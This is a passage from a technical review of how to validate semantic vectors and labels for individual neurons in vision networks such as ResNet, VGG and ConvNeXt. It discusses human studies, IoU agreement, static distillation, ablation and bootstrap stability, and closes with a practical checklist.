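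Most recent work finds directions with sparse autoencoders, as NeuronEye does, but the resulting units reproduce the layer's activations only approximately. *DUNE* compares several methods and finds that, among the earlier ones, those with the most coherent units usually change the network's behaviour the most. It also notes that a standard sparse autoencoder can learn different units when retrained, though a newer variant is more stable. DUNE's own subunits preserve the output exactly, and its abstract claims they are at least as coherent as the alternatives on several vision models, including DINOv2. These are the developers' own results.

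Autoencoder units aren't always an improvement over neurons in convolutional networks. The units of Longon and colleagues matched across networks better than neurons did, but only in a deep layer. Hesse and colleagues add that an autoencoder doesn't help someone who wants to understand an individual neuron.

The choice between learned directions and individual neurons should also depend on how much a layer encodes relative to its number of neurons. Dreyer and colleagues found more polysemanticity in narrow networks such as ResNet18, and suggested that these have too few neurons for everything they encode. In their training experiments, networks that had to distinguish many classes also had more polysemantic neurons than networks that only separated animals from objects, even though their neurons were clearer overall. Learned directions are most likely to be worth the extra work in layers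 that encode a lot with few neurons. In a wide layer where most neurons have low polysemanticity scores, it is simpler to keep the neurons and give several vectors only to the polysemantic ones.

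## Testing whether the vectors can be trusted

Han and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for semantic vectors. A test can only compare them with something else, such as people's judgement, annotated images or the network's behaviour, and each comparison supports a different kind of conclusion. Two neurons whose top images look alike to people may still have different effects in the network, and finding out requires switching them off and seeing what changes.

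### What people see in the groups

Park and colleagues tested ConceptEvo's groups of neurons with 260 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The researchers formed the groups by running K-means on the neurons' vectors, then made sets of six neurons, with five from one group and a random sixth as an intruder. Each participant judged nine sets and saw nine image patches per neuron. Participants selected the neurons that seemed to belong together and described what they had in common, without being told that a set might contain an intruder.

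The AUC was 0.90 for groups within the base network and 0.86 for groups that mixed neurons from different networks and stages of training. An AUC of 1 would mean that participants always favoured group members over intruders, and 0.5 that they couldn't tell them apart. ConceptEvo is mainly meant to represent different networks in a shared space, so the small drop for mixed groups is encouraging.

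The descriptions agreed less well. Park and colleagues turned them into vectors with a sentence encoder and measured their cosine similarity. Pairs of descriptions from the whole study had an average similarity of 0.28. For descriptions of the same group, the average was 0.40 within the base network and 0.38 across networks and epochs. Hand-picked groups reached only 0.455, so the automatic groups achieved between 57% and 69% of hand-picking's improvement over 0.28.

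Park and colleagues' earlier NeuroCartography study used a similar design with 244 participants and 99 sets, but 14% of the sets contained only random neurons. Participants judged 30.6% of the neurons in these sets to be part of a group, which shows that people readily see patterns where there are none. They wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% for hand-picked ones. The AUCs were 0.91 and 0.97, respectively, and the descriptions had similarities of 0.51 and 0.59, against a baseline of 0.30.

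However, these results don't validate NeuroCartography's vectors, because the groups appear to come from its separate clustering method, which compares top images and activation maps directly. Only the ConceptEvo study formed its groups from the vectors.

Random intruders also make both studies easy. Most neurons have nothing to do with dogs, so a method that confused dogs with horses would still do well. Taking the intruder from the nearest other group in the same layer would be a harder test. Both studies check whether the neurons in a group belong there, but not whether the method left out others that do. A group containing neurons for dog faces, tails and legs counts as a success if participants call it "dogs", but such a group doesn't help someone looking for duplicate neurons.

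Dreyer and colleagues tested similarity between neurons more directly. They chose two neurons at random and made three sets of ten image crops, one from the first neuron and two from the second. They split the second neuron's top 20 images alternately between its two sets, so those sets had no images in common. Participants had to find the odd set, state their confidence and rate how similar it was to the other two.

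Dreyer and colleagues kept 59 of 108 results. They excluded those with less than 55% correct answers, where guessing would give 33%, and those where confidence rose with the rated similarity. In the remaining results, participants found the odd set 85.6% of the time. SemanticLens's vectors identified it more than 97% of the time when the two sets with the highest cosine similarity were treated as the pair. Dreyer and colleagues point out that people on Mechanical Turk often hurry, so this doesn't prove that the vectors are more accurate than a careful person.

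The 97% also suggests that the vectors are stable, since vectors from two separate halves of a neuron's images were usually closer to each other than to another neuron's vector. But each comparison involved only one random neuron, while a search for nearest neighbours involves all of them. If a random neuron came closer 3% of the time, an average neuron in a ResNet-50's last layer would have about 61 of the 2,047 others closer to one of its half-vectors than the other half-vector was. Using all 20 images instead of ten should reduce the errors, but the test doesn't show by how much.

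A separate study tested clarity, the mean similarity between a neuron's crops. Participants chose the clearer of two sets of crops, one taken from a single neuron and the other from a different neuron for each crop. They also rated the clarity of single sets. Of the 90 results, 74 passed the filter, and the ratings correlated strongly with the calculated score. This supports using low clarity as a warning sign for weak vectors, at least in the last layers of the ResNets tested.

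All these studies show people only the strongest responses, so they have the same blind spot as vectors built from top images.

### Agreement with annotated concepts

A second check uses IoU scores, so it doesn't depend on opinions about a few images. Han and colleagues compare their learned vectors with each neuron's scores for all the Broden concepts. They report that the KL divergence between the two falls steadily during training, although training never uses Broden's annotations. They take this as evidence that the vectors encode what the neurons mean.

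The comparison is hard to assess because the paper doesn't explain how it calculates a divergence between a vector of 16 numbers and one of 1,197. KL divergence requires two sets of weights over the same items. The paper most likely calculates the cosines between neurons separately for each kind of vector, then converts each set of cosines into weights with a softmax, as in its training loss.

If so, the divergence could fall even if the vectors learned nothing about which neurons are alike. When the cosines $r$ of the learned vectors are unrelated to the cosines $t$ of the IoU rows, the divergence is approximately

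$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2}$$

The cosines between random vectors of 16 numbers have a variance of 1/16, so the second term contributes about 0.03 at the start of training. Making all the vectors identical would remove this term and lower the divergence, even though the vectors would no longer distinguish any neurons. Han and colleagues compare their result with random vectors, but identical vectors would be a better baseline.

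The vectors and the IoU scores also come from the same Broden images. Two neurons with identical activation maps on these images must have identical IoU rows, so some agreement is guaranteed. Learning the vectors from half of the images and calculating the IoU scores from the other half would make the test fairer.

A clearer version would calculate the cosine between every pair of neurons twice, once with each kind of vector, and correlate the two lists. Shuffling which learned vector belongs to which neuron and repeating the calculation, say 1,000 times, would give the chance level. Shuffling the pairs instead would underestimate how often the lists agree by chance, because each neuron occurs in many pairs.

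For most users, counting shared neighbours is more informative. In a layer of 512 neurons, a neuron's ten nearest neighbours by one kind of vector will include, by chance, an average of 0.2 of its ten nearest by the other kind. An average of three would be far above chance, but seven of the ten neighbours would still differ.

Poor agreement doesn't necessarily mean the learned vectors are wrong. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so two neurons that detect them may have meaningless IoU rows but good learned vectors. It helps to report the agreement separately for neurons that match at least one concept well.

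### Whether the vectors help to train another network

Han and colleagues also test their vectors by using them to train a smaller network. In ordinary knowledge distillation, a large trained network, the teacher, processes every training image, and a smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce both the teacher's outputs and the correct labels. Their method, static distillation, instead uses only the similarities between the teacher's semantic vectors, so the teacher doesn't have to process any images while the student trains.

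The procedure reverses the one that produced the vectors:

1. Calculate the cosines between the teacher's semantic vectors within each layer, and convert them into target weights $p$ with a softmax.
2. Run a batch of images through the student, and calculate the cosines between its activation maps in the corresponding layer.
3. Convert these cosines into weights $q$ in the same way.
4. Adjust the student so that $q$ comes closer to $p$ and its classifications improve.

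The extra loss, $L_{SKD}$, has the same formula as the loss for learning the vectors, except that the targets now come from the vectors. The student minimises $L_{CE}+\beta L_{SKD}$, where $L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss. Han and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for most pairs of networks and to 0.05 for the VGG pair.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of six pairs tested on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Relation-based methods, like static distillation, transfer relations instead of copying outputs. The fourth column gives the best result among the four competing relation-based methods.

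| Teacher and student | Student alone | Static distillation | Best other relation-based method | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 73.26 | 73.79 | 73.83 | 74.92 |
| ResNet-56, ResNet-20 | 69.06 | 70.23 | 69.95 | 70.66 |
| ResNet-110, ResNet-20 | 69.06 | 70.27 | 70.11 | 70.67 |
| ResNet-110, ResNet-32 | 71.14 | 71.86 | 72.69 | 73.08 |
| ResNet-32x4, ResNet-8x4 | 72.50 | 72.91 | 72.97 | 73.33 |
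| VGG-13, VGG-8 | 70.36 | 71.09 | 72.68 | 72.98 |

Static distillation improved every student, by 0.4 to 1.2 points, with an average gain of 0.8. Ordinary distillation did better in all six cases, with an average gain of 1.7 points. Static distillation was the best relation-based method for two pairs, with leads of 0.28 and 0.16 points. Its scores are averages over three runs, while the other methods' scores come from an earlier paper. Han and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so these leads may be due to chance.

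The method also requires the teacher's layer and the student's layer to have the same number of neurons, because every neuron in one needs a counterpart in the other. This is a serious restriction for a method meant to produce smaller networks, since the student can have fewer layers but not narrower ones.

The extra loss might improve the student by making its neurons less similar to one another, whichever teacher neurons the vectors describe. The paper reports no control to rule this out, so the gains don't show that the vectors contain useful knowledge about the teacher.

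In a plain network like VGG, shuffling the vectors among the neurons of a layer wouldn't work as a control. The student's neurons start with random weights, so none of them has a role yet. Shuffling only renumbers the neurons and leaves the relations between them the same, so the student should learn equally well. A proper control has to change the relations, for example by replacing the teacher's vectors with random ones whose cosines vary just as much. Setting the same target similarity for every pair of neurons would also show how much of the gain comes from spreading the neurons apart.

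Another way to test usefulness is to create a fault deliberately and see whether the vectors reveal it. Park and colleagues trained several networks with learning rates that were too high and used differential entropy to measure how widely the neurons' vectors were spread. The fault clearly affected the spread. In the VGG-16 that quickly lost most of its concepts, entropy fell from 1.89 at epoch 3 to 1.48 at epoch 12 and −1.80 at epoch 13, while in a properly trained VGG-16 it rose from 1.10 to 2.09.

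Park and colleagues suggest using this spread to decide whether to stop a failing run, but their numbers don't support a simple rule. An InceptionV3 recovered after its entropy fell to 1.32, yet they considered a ConvNeXt unlikely to recover although its entropy was still 1.52 at the last reported epoch. The values may not be comparable between architectures, and a few failed runs are not enough to find a reliable cut-off.

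### Switching neurons off

None of the tests so far shows that neurons with similar vectors do similar work in the network. The most direct test is to switch off individual neurons and record which classes suffer. With 1,000 classes, this gives each neuron $k$ a damage profile

$$\mathbf{d}_k=\bigl(\Delta_k(1),\,\Delta_k(2),\,\dots,\,\Delta_k(1000)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta_k(c)$ is how much the score for class $c$ falls, on average, on images of that class. If the semantic vectors capture what neurons do, pairs with a high cosine between their vectors should also tend to have a high cosine between their damage profiles. The comparison needs the same chance baseline as the one with IoU rows.

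Duplicate neurons need to be switched off together as well as separately. Either can compensate for the loss of the other, so both may look unimportant when tested one at a time. Suppose a network recognises 90% of dogs, and switching off either neuron A or neuron B alone lowers this to 89%. If their effects were independent, switching off both should leave about 88%. If accuracy instead falls to 75%, each was probably compensating for the other.

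The control for a group of neurons should be another group from the same layer whose neurons are active about equally often, because switching off very active neurons usually lowers accuracy more, whatever they detect. Switching off a group of dog neurons should also lower accuracy more on the dog classes than on the car classes. A general fall in accuracy shows only that the neurons mattered.

A failed test doesn't prove the vectors are wrong, because neurons with similar meanings can have different functions, as the neurons for zebra stripes and boarfish stripes do. The test is therefore essential for removing or merging neurons, but less important for just finding neurons that respond to stripes.

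ConceptEvo's intervention experiment answers a different question. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether a change in a neuron during training mattered for a particular class. They score the change for image $x$ as

$$S_n(x)=\nabla h_c\bigl(Z^t(x)\bigr)\cdot\Delta Z_n(x)$$

Here $Z^t(x)$ contains the layer's activations at the earlier epoch $t$, and $h_c$ converts them into a score for class $c$. The last factor, $\Delta Z_n(x)$, is the change in neuron $n$'s activation map by the later epoch. A positive score means a small step in the direction of the change would raise the class score. The importance of the change is the share of the class's images with a positive score. For example, when a VGG-16 neuron went from detecting orange circles to detecting hands, the change had an importance of 0.92 for "bow tie", presumably because most ImageNet photographs of bow ties show a person wearing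 one.

To test these scores, they ranked the neurons in each layer by importance and divided them into four equal groups. In the network from the later epoch, they reset one group's activation maps to their earlier values and measured accuracy. They did this for 100 random classes in VGG-16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt. Resetting the most important quarter reduced accuracy the most, while resetting the least important quarter sometimes improved it. Resetting a random quarter had an effect between those of the second and third groups.

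This is good evidence that the importance scores work, but the formula for them doesn't use the semantic vectors. Park and colleagues would have got the same result with random numbers in place of every vector. The experiment therefore shows which changes mattered, but not whether ConceptEvo describes those changes correctly or puts the right neurons together.

The melanoma experiment with SemanticLens comes closer to testing the vectors, because it used them to choose which 40 neurons to remove. But the pruned network was still very sensitive to artefacts, which is weak support for the selection. A successful selection should have reduced this sensitivity much more than removing 40 other neurons would.

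### Whether other images give the same vectors

All the methods use a limited set of probe images, and a different set would give somewhat different vectors. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* measures how much the choice of images affects the labels, using a bootstrap, which draws a new set of images from the original one, with some repeated and others left out. The researchers did this 100 times, relabelled every neuron each time, and counted how often each neuron's most common label came up.

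In a ResNet-50, a neuron's most common label was assigned in 79% of runs with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. In ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, it was assigned in only 28% and 54%. With Network Dissection, it took about two labels per neuron to cover 90% of the runs in the ResNet-50, but seven in ConvNeXt. A method that is stable on one network may therefore be unreliable on another.

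These results are about labels, and we can extend them to vectors only by inference. Neuron D from the table of IoU scores has the label "wheel" because it scores 0.08 on wheels and 0.07 on dogs. If another sample swapped these two scores, the label would change to "dog", but the old and new rows would have a cosine of 0.99. Conversely, if neuron A's score for cats fell from 0.08 to 0, its label would still be "dog", but its old and new rows would have a cosine of only 0.84.

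It is better to apply the bootstrap to the vectors themselves. This means rebuilding them from each new sample and recording how many of each neuron's ten nearest neighbours stay the same. It need not take long, because the network has to process the original images only once. For CLIP-Dissect on a ConvNeXt, 100 bootstrap runs with about 1,200 concepts added roughly 30% to the running time. With 20,000 concepts, the runs took longer than calculating the activations.

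For methods that use only a few top images, splitting the dataset into two random halves is simpler than bootstrapping and gives two vectors computed from separate sets of images. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, so a neuron's 30 top images would include many repeats.

One result in the paper does apply directly to rows of scores. For the IoU of one neuron and one concept, the error stays below

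$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of images in which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta$ divided by the number of concepts makes the bound hold for all concepts at once, which covers a complete row. For 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, keeping the error below 0.04 takes about 3,400 such images per concept.

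This is only a rough guide because the formula assumes one yes-or-no answer per image, while Network Dissection counts pixels. Pixels from the same image are not independent, so a million pixels from a few photographs are much weaker evidence than a million separate images.

Rare concepts are a bigger problem for AUC scores. With 60,000 probe images, the corresponding bound on the error is about 0.03 for a concept that occurs in 6,000 of them, but 0.73 for one that occurs in only ten, which is too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's simulations, AUC and recall were also much less accurate than IoU and precision for a concept that occurred in one in 1,000 images.

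Such errors can add up to a large part of a vector. Suppose a neuron has an AUC of 0.9 for ten common concepts, and the table also includes 100 unrelated concepts with ten images each. Each of these 100 scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. After subtracting 0.5 from every score, this neuron's vectors from two separate sets of images would have a cosine of only about 0.66. Leaving out concepts with very few images would remove most of this error.

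The paper also proposes a set of likely labels for each neuron, with a guaranteed probability that the right one is included. The bootstrap frequencies are useful, but the guarantee is doubtful. It assumes the 100 runs are independent, but they all draw on the same images and would share any bias in them. The formula in the theorem and the one at the end of its proof also have $p$ and $1-p$ swapped.

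A bootstrap can't show how the vectors would change with a different kind of image. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, so does every cow in every bootstrap sample. To find out, the builder has to repeat the analysis with another dataset, preferably one that shows the concepts in unusual places.

Learned vectors also depend on their random starting values. Retraining them on the same network with different seeds shows whether each neuron's neighbours stay the same.

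### Tests with known answers

Other recent work tests neuron labels and the measures used to score them. CoSy (2024), a framework for evaluating text descriptions of neurons, uses a measure called MAD, which is the neuron's average activation on images with the described concept minus its average on images without it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two sanity checks for comparing such measures. Both papers address whether a description fits a neuron, so passing their tests doesn't show that the distances between neurons are right.

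Similar checks for vectors are easy to build by adding artificial neurons whose correct neighbours are known. A copy of neuron A with all its activations halved should be A's nearest neighbour. If it isn't, the method is sensitive to the scale of the activations.

A harder test is to create a mixed neuron by scaling the activation maps of two unrelated neurons to the same maximum and adding them. The mixed neuron's vector should be closer to those of the two original neurons than to almost any others. Testing 100 random pairs gives a success rate, which the published examples of vector addition lack. Repeating the test with one neuron in each pair at a third of its strength shows whether the method misses weaker meanings, as a method that builds vectors from top images probably will.

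The opposite check is to run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. Even random filters respond to some colours and edges, so a few sensible groups are to be expected. But if people find the groups almost as coherent as those from the trained network, the coherence may come from the encoder or the choice of images. The human studies would be more convincing if they included this baseline alongside the hand-picked groups.

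### A checklist

1. Decide what nearness has to mean for the task: active on the same images, active in the same places, or doing the same job.
2. Add copies and mixtures of existing neurons, and report how often the method finds the originals.
3. Build the vectors from two separate halves of the images, and count how many of each neuron's ten nearest neighbours are the same.
4. Repeat the analysis with a different dataset and, if the method uses one, a different encoder.
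5. Compare the neighbours with those from IoU rows, using images that played no part in building the vectors.
6. When asking people, take the intruders from similar groups and include some completely random sets.
7. Before removing or merging neurons, switch them off separately and together, and compare the damage with that from equally active neurons in the same layer.
8. Report results for all neurons or a random sample, since a few well-chosen pictures can make almost any method look good.
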